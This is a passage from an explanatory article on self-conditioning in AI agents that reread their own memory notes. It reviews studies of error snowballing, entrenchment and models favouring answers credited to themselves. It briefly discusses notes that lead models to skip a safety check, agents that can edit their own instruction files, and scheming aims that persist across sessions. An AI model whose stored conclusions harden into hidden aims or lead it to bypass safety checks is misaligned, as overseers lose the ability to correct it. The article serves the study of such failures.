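# Self-conditioning in AI agents that read their own earlier memory entries

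## How an agent's notes become its own input

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small fragment (a token) at a time. An AI agent is a language model with tools: it runs commands, opens files, sends messages and acts on the results. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Many agents also write notes to a file during one task and read them at the start of another, perhaps days later, so the model's earlier output becomes part of its input. Self-conditioning is the effect that a model's own earlier outputs, when present in its context, have on what it produces next. Experiments show that a model's errors can make further errors more likely within a single conversation. Notes could cause the same thing to happen between conversations.

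### Context and sessions

The context is all the text available to a model when it produces its next output. For an agent, this includes the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the contents of opened files, the results of commands, and whatever the model has written so far. The model's only other source of information is its weights, which are numbers set during training that don't change in ordinary use. The weights may contain a lot about why software deployments fail in general, but information about a deployment that failed last Tuesday has to come from the context.

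A session is one run of an agent. It starts with a fresh context, apart from what the surrounding software loads from memory. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

An agent can't keep adding to the same context indefinitely, because every model has a maximum context length and performance suffers well before that limit. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for the decline in how accurately models recall information from the context as it fills up. The architecture relates every token to every other, so n tokens produce about n² relationships, and attention is spread across more of them as the context grows. Long-running agents therefore use compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that is nearing the limit and continues from the summary in a new context. Even within one long task, then, a model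 may be working from its own account of events that are no longer in its context.

### What agents keep between sessions

Anthropic defines agent memory as knowledge that an agent gains from its work and keeps across sessions in separate storage, with no change to the weights, according to *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's memory research.

A raw transcript is the word-for-word record of a session, with every message, command and result. It preserves the evidence, but it is long, and loading many transcripts would fill the context again. A note (or memory entry) is text that an agent stores in one session and that it or a later session can read. Notes are short because the agent has already selected and interpreted the material. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) says that the model must choose what to remember "before it knows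 what's next".

Retrieved records are pieces of stored text, such as transcript passages or notes, that a search pulls into the context because they resemble the task at hand. A record that the search misses has no influence. Identity files, by contrast, describe who the agent is and how it should behave, and the software loads them at every start, whatever the task. *Memorix* (2026), a study of how agents select memories, makes the same distinction for coding agents, where the software injects rule files in full before work begins and ordinary files enter the context only when the agent opens them.

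OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running a personal agent on one's own machine, uses all of these. A file named SOUL.md holds the agent's personality and values, USER.md describes the user, MEMORY.md holds long-term facts and decisions, and dated files hold daily notes. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, "The model only remembers what gets saved to disk". Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory for two weeks. In their set-up, the software put the identity and instruction files into the model's context on every turn. The agent could edit all of these files, including its operating instructions, so text it wrote could become part of its later instructions.

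OpenClaw also runs a background process called "dreaming" that moves material from the daily notes into MEMORY.md. To qualify, an item must pass a score threshold and have been retrieved often enough, by varied enough searches. The process excludes material from untrusted sources, but an agent's own conclusions are eligible. Frequent retrieval helps a conclusion qualify, though it may not make the conclusion more likely to be true.

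### The loop

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of memory designs, writes the process as a pair of equations. A slightly simpler version is enough here. Number the sessions k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let xₖ be everything that reaches session k from outside the agent's notes (the task, the user's words, the results of commands), Mₖ the store of notes at the start of the session, and yₖ what the agent produces. Then

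yₖ = π(xₖ, R(Mₖ, xₖ))

Mₖ₊₁ = U(Mₖ, nₖ)

where π is the model, R picks out the part of the store that enters the context, nₖ is the part of yₖ that the agent saves as a note, and U updates the store. U can do more than append. It may merge entries, shorten them, resolve contradictions or delete. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) treats this upkeep as a stage of its own, "evolution", between the formation of a memory and its retrieval, and not every stage need run at every step.

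Suppose an agent is deploying a new version of a web shop. The deployment script has to call a payment vendor's API, the interface that other companies' software uses to exchange data with the vendor's. The script hangs at that call and fails twice. The agent raises the time limit, the third attempt succeeds, and the user is satisfied. Before the session ends, the agent writes a note: "the vendor's API may be unreliable; not checked".

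After the first two steps of the loop, acting and writing, the software stores the note. A week later another deployment fails, a new session opens, and the software retrieves the note, either because a search matched the word "deployment" or because the note is in a file that always loads. The model reads the note along with the new error log and acts again, and those eight words may influence what it does. It may also write a second note, which will be partly a product of the first.

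Substituting one equation into the other brings out the point that matters most:

yₖ₊₁ = π(xₖ₊₁, R(U(Mₖ, nₖ), xₖ₊₁))

The earlier evidence, xₖ, is no longer in the input. Unless the agent also keeps transcripts and rereads them, last week's events can affect this week's decision only through nₖ. Du stresses that decisions determine what the agent writes and that the writing shapes later decisions, and warns that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

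### What the later session can no longer see

In the second session the model has the new task, the new log, its identity files and the note, but not the old log. Without the old log, it cannot determine that there were two failures and then a success, or that the success followed a longer time limit. The old log might also have contained a hint that a colleague had changed a firewall rule that morning. The note still includes the words "not checked", but not what the agent failed to check, which could be the vendor's status page or its own network. The model also cannot determine whether the note came from an hour's careful work or was a guess made at the end of the session.

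Agents do save guesses of this kind in practice. 杨 reports that on a database question-answering test where models could write lessons from their wrong answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote only unverified guesses, while the later Opus 5 stored rules it had verified.

How much a later session can recover depends on how the software loads and stores its files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes notes to itself using a feature called auto memory. According to Anthropic's documentation, every conversation starts by loading the first 200 lines or 25KB of the index file, whichever limit comes first, and the model opens the more detailed files only when it needs them. A time stamp shows when the agent last wrote to a memory file. By default, Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a retention period but keeps memory files until the user or the model edits or deletes them, so the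 agent's conclusions can outlast the evidence for them.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent whose memory file comes with the instruction "No timestamps, dates, or session references". A reader of that file cannot tell whether a claim was written this morning or months ago. OpenClaw, by contrast, recommends that any note bearing on what the agent should do include the conditions under which it applies, when it expires, and who its source is.

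Keeping raw logs makes it possible to correct an agent's mistaken notes. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude was playing the video game *Pokémon Red* and wrote down the wrong location for a building. It then kept following its own note and went in circles. According to 杨, it stopped only after a background review compared the note with the raw logs of earlier sessions, found the error and rewrote the entry.

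### Persistence, drift and entrenchment

A note that merely persists has the same wording many sessions later, and the agent gives it the same weight. In the running example, the agent reads that the vendor's API may be unreliable, treats this as a lead and checks the vendor's status page. Even if the note is false, it has done no harm, because the agent still treats it as an unchecked suspicion.

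A note drifts when its content changes. After a few rewritings, the entry might be "deployments need a long time limit", which is a claim about something else. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. They had the model repeatedly rewrite a store of lessons drawn from those puzzles, with the correct solutions available, and its accuracy on them fell to about 54%. This drop shows that the lessons became less useful, which can happen without anyone becoming more confident in them. But Zhang and colleagues also list "confident-but-incorrect procedures" among the results, so drift and overconfidence can occur together.

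Entrenchment means that a stored conclusion becomes firmer, or harder to overturn, than the evidence for it warrants, whether or not the conclusion is true. It can happen if rewriting a note removes the hedge (the wording that marks a claim as uncertain, here "may" and "not checked") and leaves "the vendor's API is unreliable". It can also happen if the note stays the same but the agent behaves as though the matter were settled.

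Du gives an example much like the payment vendor case. An agent wrongly concludes that a certain API always returns errors with a certain parameter, avoids that call from then on, and so never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. In the notation above, the note has changed the later x. If the web-shop agent routes every payment around the vendor, its logs will never contain a successful call to that vendor, and the agent will see no reason to reconsider.

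A remark can change an agent's notes without much effect on its later answers. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested what assistants do with a passing remark in an otherwise unrelated chat, such as one about organising a garage. The assistants usually stored the remark as a trait of the user. Their notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 5% without the remark. The effect on later answers was much weaker. The rate at which answers left out important information rose clearly for only one of the five models, DeepSeek, where it was eight percentage points higher than after the same chat without the remark. Someone who inspected only the notes would have overestimated the problem for the other four.

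### When it is rational to rely on a note

Agents still have good reason to trust their notes. An agent that ignored its memory would retry on Monday the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Du cites a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, on which agents with active memory completed over 80% and agents with only a long context completed about 45%. Du also compares the memory store to a "belief state", a decision theory term for a summary of past observations that stands in for a situation the agent cannot observe directly. On that view, a note is what remains of evidence that the later session cannot get any other way, so an agent that discarded the note because it could no longer see the evidence would lose that evidence too.

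Reliance on a note becomes entrenchment when an agent counts the note as new evidence at each reading. Suppose that before any failure, the chance that the vendor is at fault in such cases is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and that what the first session saw is three times as likely if the vendor is at fault as if it isn't. The odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 43%, so "may be unreliable" is a fair summary. A second session that reads the note and learns nothing new should also be at 43%, even after ten readings. But if it counts the note as a new observation of the same strength, the odds rise to 9 to 4, or 69%. Repeating the mistake brings a third session to 87% and a fourth to 95%, though no outside evidence (information from the world or a person, not the agent's own notes) has entered since the first day.

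In practice, nobody knows the right weight to give a note, so it is hard for an observer to tell justified reliance from undue deference. An agent that relies heavily on a note may be respecting evidence that is no longer available. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) avoids this problem by having a model write a lasting lesson from a run whose outcome was pure chance, then giving a later session both the lesson and the evidence. The lesson contains no information that the later session lacks, so lost evidence can't justify deferring to it.

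### The central question

Agents that read their own earlier notes may entrench what they wrote, so that a tentative conclusion, a plan or a grievance becomes a standing commitment without new evidence. This matters for AI safety because agents now act with real permissions over long periods, and a careless sentence reread a few times could cause such an error without an attacker or a flaw in the original training. Notes may also influence an agent more than the events they record. In tests of whether two Claude models would skip a safety check, *The Memory Trap* (2026) found that self-written notes had a larger effect than raw transcripts of the same interactions in all eight comparisons. Developers who test a model only in single, fresh sessions would miss a disposition that builds up in its files. Some arguments about scheming, in which a model pursues aims it hides from its developers,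 also depend on whether aims can last from one session to the next. However, people can read a memory file and delete a line, which is much easier than finding a belief in a model's weights.

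## How errors in the context produce more errors

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of text that people wrote. In use, it adds each token it picks to the context and predicts the next one from the lengthened text, so within a few sentences it is continuing its own writing, including any errors. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If the context contains a column of sums with mistakes, another sum with a mistake is a likely continuation. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) trace an early remedy to Ranzato and colleagues, who in 2015 proposed reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own output, so that it would learn to correct a mistake instead of adding to it.

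### Repetition loops and snowballing

The simplest symptom was the repetition loop, in which an early language model repeated a sentence until it reached the output limit, because each copy in the context made another copy more likely. Milder versions persist in newer models. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether people would buy a pill that promised a flat stomach in three days. Fifty fresh replies were all worded differently, but when the conversation already contained the same reply five times, 44 of the next 50 were identical. Agents repeat their actions in a similar way. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that agents copy their own earlier responses as if they were examples supplied for them to follow.

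Factual errors can build up in a similar way. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then an explanation containing at least one more false claim. When asked about these mistakes separately, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own and GPT-4 87%. Most of the mistakes therefore came from justifying an answer already in the context rather than from a lack of knowledge.

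Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models only on correct maths solutions. When a model started on a quantity that it couldn't yet compute, a simple classifier reading its internal activations could detect the problem about 60% of the time. The model continued anyway because it couldn't erase what it had written. Pretraining on solutions that contained errors and immediate corrections made the models more accurate, but light fine-tuning on the same material barely helped.

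In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured snowballing by checking the claims in long factual answers from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the model with 8 billion weights, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model was still far more accurate overall, with 29% of its claims unsupported after a supported one, against 74% for the smallest. Unsupported claims could also cluster because some topics are hard throughout, but the effect remained when Chakrabarti used only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. The model's uncertainty about its next token halved within one token of the false claim, so a detector based on uncertainty gave weaker warnings about the claims that followed.

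### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues studied why models fail at long tasks made of easy steps. They put a dictionary in the context that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the user named one or more words, and the model added their numbers to a running total and reported it. For example, if "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. The task required no outside knowledge or planning because the dictionary contained the numbers and the user specified each step.

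With one word per turn, all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Models did almost perfectly when they only looked up numbers or only added two numbers. The difficulty came from keeping the total up to date while doing both.

A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, a model that is ten too high at turn 40 but adds correctly from then on is scored as correct from turn 41. Carrying an early error forward in the total therefore couldn't lower later scores, but accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on.

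A model's accuracy could fall over many turns because its own mistakes accumulate in the context, or simply because the context gets longer, which lowers accuracy whatever it contains. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones in the same format, chose what share of them had wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the invented replies contain no errors, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 is due to length. Any further drop as the share of errors rises is due to the errors, because the length stays the same.

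Accuracy dropped as the history grew longer and as more of it was wrong. Larger models largely overcame the effect of length. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the biggest Qwen3, all with more than 200 billion weights, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they still got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues relate this to in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its context. A model that is good at following correct examples is also good at following incorrect ones, which would explain why size doesn't prevent the effect of errors.

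This is good evidence that errors in the context cause more errors, because the experimenters set the error rate themselves. But the task was artificial, and the invented errors were random numbers with no supporting argument.

### What removed the effect

In thinking mode, where the Qwen3 models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models aim at the right answer more than at a plausible continuation. Another possible explanation they give is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently. When the researchers read the reasoning, they found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

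Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect, though this test was less well controlled because it is hard to fabricate a history in which the reasoning fits the wrong answers. When asked to recheck their previous total before each turn, Google's Gemma 3 models improved at first, but then filled their context with checking and failed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while doing it.

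A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context, worked better. Gemma 3 12B kept going longer as the window got shorter. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) starts from a similar observation that a model behaves better with a short context than with a long one, well enough for the short-context version to teach the long-context version.

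With the window, the model makes fewer new errors, but any error already in the total is permanent, because the model can no longer recompute the total once the old words have dropped out of the context.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in more realistic tasks, using annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in roughly 48% of failures on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% on GAIA (research questions for a general assistant). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results in an endless loop. In an ALFWorld run, an early omission "set a precedent for all subsequent memory outputs", and those outputs didn't list the objects the agent had already visited. These percentages are much weaker evidence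 than the running-sum results because they depend on how people interpreted the annotations, and because an agent may repeat an action when a task is too hard for it, regardless of its history.

### How far a small error rate goes

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The probability of getting H steps right in a row is p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. To find the longest task that succeeds with probability s, set the two equal and take logarithms:

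p^H = s, so H × ln(p) = ln(s), and H = ln(s)/ln(p)

With s = 0.5, a model that gets 99% of steps right has a horizon of 69 steps. At 99.9%, the horizon is 693. When p is close to 1, H is approximately 0.693/(1 − p), so cutting the error rate tenfold makes the horizon about ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks.

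Self-conditioning doesn't change H under these assumptions, because H depends only on the steps before the first mistake, when the context has no errors. The effect appears in tasks where an agent can continue after a mistake. As an illustration, suppose the error rate is 1% when the context has no errors and doubles after each error. The average wait for the next error is one divided by the current rate, so it falls from 100 steps to 50, then to 25.

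| Error | Average step at which it occurs, constant 1% rate | Average step, rate doubling after each error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 200 | 150 |
| Third | 300 | 175 |
| Fourth | 400 | 188 |
| Fifth | 500 | 194 |
| Sixth | 600 | 197 |

By step 200, an agent with a constant error rate has made two mistakes on average, which a reviewer could probably fix. The agent whose error rate doubles with each mistake is getting most steps wrong. Doubling is a steep assumption. Chakrabarti's ratio of 1.71 for a single preceding error isn't far below it, but that ratio comes from a different task and doesn't show that the increases multiply with each further error.

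A fresh session should start with a 1% error rate again, because the old mistakes are no longer in its context. If a note carried over the effect of one error, the session would start at 2%, and its horizon would be 34 steps instead of 69.

### Errors that multiply and errors that persist

Scores on a long task can fall for several reasons, which Serval (2026) scored separately in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, it had to write how many records it had seen so far, copy a code, add two integers and flag any repeated code. Its own answers stayed in the context.

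Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the counter never failed. Local processing, meaning the code and the sum, went wrong on about 0.4% to 0.5% of steps throughout. The error rate for recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The model failed to recognize codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and it increasingly flagged new codes as old ones. Earlier errors can't fully account for this rise. It remained when Serval counted only steps with no previous error of any kind, although that left only five errors in the second half. Someone who saw only a combined score could have mistaken this rise for self-conditioning.

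Serval then planted an error at around step 100 by changing the counter in the model's own last line to a number ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model counted on from the wrong number without correcting it. Every later step would be correct under the scoring that Sinha and colleagues used, because each adds one to the number before it. So a mistake in the context can raise the rate of new mistakes, as in the running-sum experiment, or remain as a false premise in later work that is otherwise sound.

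When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the counter returned to it in all 20 runs, usually within one step. In a harder version, irrelevant text before every message led to counting errors in 15 of 20 runs, and a correct reminder before every message prevented all of those failures. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of 15 runs that received one, 5 never recovered, 4 recovered and later relapsed, and 4 stayed correct to the end. The experimenter, who knew the right answer, supplied the reminders. A deployed agent would need some other source for the right answer.

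### Tests on newer models

Several groups ran related tests in 2026 on stronger models and more ordinary tasks. Nam and colleagues put wrong answers into the assistant's earlier turns and asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same question again. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% on problems about shapes and by 36% on coding problems. In smaller open models, accuracy fell by 10% to 42% after one planted mistake and by 24% to 62% after five.

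Researchers also measured how much a model's answers varied when it answered the same four-option question 50 times. They used entropy, which is 2 when the model picks all four options equally often and 0 when it always picks the same one. For Qwen3-4B, entropy was 0.78 with no history, 0.15 after two turns that contained a planted wrong answer and 0.02 after ten. The planted answers were picked at random from the wrong options and carried no evidence, so the model settled on an answer because it was already in the context. This is close to entrenchment within a single context. Training on examples with planted errors made models about 43% more accurate, in relative terms, when their history contained mistakes, but it didn't reliably help them correct their own mistakes over several attempts.

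Real conversations show a smaller effect. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 carried over errors or habits from its earlier replies in about 14% of its turns. In one example, a user received code for one clustering method and then asked for another, and the model kept a setting that belonged only to the first. When the researchers replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This suggests that the content of the replies was responsible rather than the length of the context, though in some cases the problem might have disappeared on any second attempt.

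Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the models answer the last message again. Across five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but there were large effects in both directions. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, removing the old replies turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. Scores for calling software functions rose by 0.22, while scores for writing code fell by 0.13, presumably because the earlier code was useful. Earlier reasoning can also be useful. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping it in the context improved Qwen3 models' use of tools over several turns by about 2% to 5%.

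The most important test for memory required thinking models to use the earlier text. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 such models a problem and a wrong draft solution, and told them to verify the draft before writing their own solution. Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on competition maths. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 52% to 18% on one set. Accuracy still dropped on most tasks when the models were told that the draft was wrong. On a number puzzle whose solutions can be compared by structure, the new solutions resembled the wrong draft more than solutions written without a draft did.

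The strongest models were much less affected. With one wrong draft, GPT-5 lost at most about six points on any of the four maths contests, and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about four. Those figures come from only 10 to 21 problems per contest, and frontier models have improved considerably since. A wrong draft may now lower their scores very little on problems like these, where the context contains everything needed to check it.

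### From the context to a stored note

A new session works like a very short sliding window. It removes the long context and the earlier mistakes that a model might have continued, so the rising error rate in the running-sum experiment should mostly reset. But it also removes the evidence behind the web-shop agent's note about the payment vendor, so the agent can't rework the note, just as a model with a short window can't recompute a total from words it no longer has.

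The persistence of a false premise should therefore carry over better than the rising error rate. A note resembles Serval's counter because the next session takes a value from an earlier one and builds on it. The agent could then work carefully and correctly from a mistaken value. However, the counter is deliberately trivial, and the model's task was to continue it. A note that ends in "not checked" gives the agent a reason to verify the value first.

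Thinking may protect an agent less across sessions than it did in the running sum. There, all the words and their numbers were still in the conversation, so a model could ignore its old answers and lose nothing. An agent that ignores a note loses the information in it. Cheng and colleagues tested a similar situation by having GPT-OSS-20B solve a problem, then repeatedly asking it to improve its latest attempt in a new prompt. Each prompt included the full problem but only the previous attempt, much as an agent starts a session with only its notes, and accuracy gradually declined. When the model instead made independent attempts and took the most common answer, accuracy rose. GPT-OSS-20B was among the models that wrong drafts hurt most, but it could always check its attempt against the full problem. An agent with only a note has less to check against, though it can often gather new evidence,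 for example by calling the vendor's API again.

The amount of repetition also differs. The injected histories contained up to a hundred replies in an identical format, and the effect grew with the share that were wrong. A single line in a memory file is a much weaker pattern. A line in a file that loads on every turn, as the identity files did in the OpenClaw set-up of Shapira and colleagues, is closer to Serval's repeated reminder, which worked where a single reminder often failed. However, Serval's reminders were always true, and a sentence an agent wrote at the end of a long session may not be.

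## Whether models defend conclusions labelled as their own

When the web-shop agent reads "the vendor's API may be unreliable; not checked", the words may influence it simply because they are in the context, as a colleague's message would. They may also have extra influence because the model treats them as its own earlier conclusion. The running-sum experiment can't separate the two effects, because all the wrong totals appeared in the model's own replies.

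To test the effect of authorship, researchers keep the content the same and change only its apparent author, so any difference in the model's behaviour comes from the attribution. Chat software marks each message as coming from the user or from the model, and an experimenter can put the same sentence in either kind of message. The experimenter can also add a label such as "your previous answer". Both methods are forms of self-attribution.

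### Answers the model could and couldn't see

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak in Thailand. A second prompt asked for a final answer and either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". The prompt also described another model, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%, which agreed, disagreed or had its own answer replaced by "xx". This adviser was fictional, so the researchers controlled its advice. They could also record the model's initial confidence and then remove every trace of its first answer, which is impossible with a human participant.

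Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this gave it no new information. An agent makes the same mistake on a larger scale when it counts a note as fresh evidence each time it reads it.

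Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for this choice-supportive bias, and their results support the one in which the model needs to regard the answer as its own. The bias disappeared when they credited the first answer to a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed that answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The bias was about as large with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, which counts against the explanation that text in the context outweighs knowledge in the weights. The model was also still reading the question rather than merely copying what it saw. On a trivial task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers always displayed a wrong first answer, and the model dropped it 74.5% of the time, compared with only 8.8% for its real answers.

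Yet the same model gave too much weight to opposing advice. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only about 1.1 times as far as it should have after supportive advice. Suppose it is 80% sure of option b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks a. The odds on b should fall from 4 to 1 to 12 to 7, a probability of 63%, so an ideal reasoner would keep b. Gemma's confidence would fall to about 37%, and it would switch. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched in 39% of cases with its first answer visible and in 85% with it hidden.

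GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when the answers were visible. The o1-preview result is useful because o1-preview is a thinking model, though the researchers gave it only 150 questions per condition.

### Text in the model's own turn

In the experiment with visible answers, the first answer stood in the model's turn and the prompt also called it "your original answer". Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested the effect of place by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's reply. Tsui's measure, the blind spot, is

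1 − (success rate with the error in the model's turn) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when the error it must correct is its own rather than a user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models had the knowledge to correct many of these mistakes.

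Tsui's explanation is that models see few corrections in training. The typical example in the ordinary fine-tuning datasets Tsui examined contained no words that mark a change of course, such as "wait" or "however". The typical example contained 30 such words in one dataset of text from thinking models and 170 in another. But planted errors exaggerate the problem. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made naturally and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

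When an error is in the model's own turn, the model is also partway through a reply, whereas it starts a new reply after reading an error in a user's message. Tsui therefore limits the claim to the role in which the error appears, not who wrote it. An agent reads a note at the start of a session or when it opens a file, so its situation is closer to reading a user's message.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put each of the four options of a multiple-choice question in the model's turn or the user's and asked the model how likely the option was to be correct. Six open models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the option was in their own turn, depending on how the researchers asked. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points. Only one option can be correct, so a model's confidence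 in the four should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% for options in the model's turn and between 135% and 243% for options in the user's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it must have been confident in it. That would be a reasonable inference about an answer the model had really given, but the experimenters had inserted all four. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect, making the user's answers more credible to the model. The question about percentages referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so some of the difference may come from the wording. Verbal labels can matter, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that models acting as judges also give identical work higher scores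 when a label credits it to them.

### Positions the models never held

An agent's note can contain a conclusion that the current session wouldn't reach by itself. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, created this situation with 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm. They first had eight models place themselves on a seven-point scale between two options. For most of the models they read off the probability of each point directly, which shows changes too small to alter the final answer. Then they took a point that the model had not preferred and planted it in one of three ways:

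- As a memory: "Note that your previous answer was X".
- As an instruction: "Consider position X when answering".
- As a suggestion: "Some people think position X is reasonable".

The model counted as having adopted the planted position if it then gave that position a higher probability than its original choice. In the cases of adoption, a second stage added an argument for the original choice. The last column of the table gives the share of these cases in which the model still favoured the planted position.

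| Model | Adopted as a memory | Adopted as an instruction | Adopted as a suggestion | Kept after a counterargument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 76% | 29% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 55% | 36% | 31% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 90% | 47% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 97% | 30% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 85% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 53% | 9% | 29% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 42% | 73% | 28% | 28% |
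| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 54% | 6% | 47% |

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-2.5 adopted 80% to 100% of the positions presented as their own previous answers. The other five models, which Wang and Koch call newer, adopted 12% to 42%. Wang and Koch connect the drop with efforts to reduce sycophancy, but the experiment can't show whether age, capability or a particular kind of training made the difference, because the newer models are also generally more capable. The division by age is also rough. Phi-4 is grouped with the newer models here, but with the older or smaller models elsewhere in the same work.

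The credited author also affected how often models adopted planted positions. All eight models adopted more positions credited to themselves than to another AI, and none adopted more from the user than from itself. GPT-4o adopted 91% of the positions credited to itself, 44% of those credited to the user and 17% of those credited to another AI. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 13%, 11% and 8%. Qwen-3.7-Max still showed a large gap, adopting 41% of the positions credited to itself and 13% to 14% of those credited to the others.

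Wang and Koch then tried to identify which words were responsible. "Note that your previous answer was X" contains both a directive ("Note that") and a possessive ("your"). On 20 dilemmas, they removed one, the other or both, ending with the neutral "An earlier response to this question was: X". Pooled over four models, removing "your" clearly reduced adoption, while removing "Note that" alone made no significant difference. The individual models behaved differently, however:

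- GPT-4o needed both parts. It adopted 81% of positions with the full wording, 24% with only "your", 13% with only "Note that" and 11% with neither.
- Qwen-3.7-Max needed only "your", which produced 36% adoption, compared with 10% for the neutral wording.
- GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini responded about equally to all four versions.

The word "your" had a large effect in two of the four models, though in one of them mainly in combination with the directive.

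Moral dilemmas favour this effect because they have no agreed answer. In a separate part of the work, Wang and Koch gave four models arguments for positions at varying distances from their own view. On moral questions, models generally moved less towards distant positions than towards nearby ones. On 17 factual questions the pattern mostly disappeared, and Qwen-3.7-Max didn't move at all. This test used arguments rather than planted previous answers, and it had only 17 factual questions, but it gives some reason to expect that models adopt planted answers less often when they know the correct one. The question of what caused last week's failed deployment falls somewhere in between, because it has a right answer that the model doesn't already know.

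### Adopting a position and maintaining it

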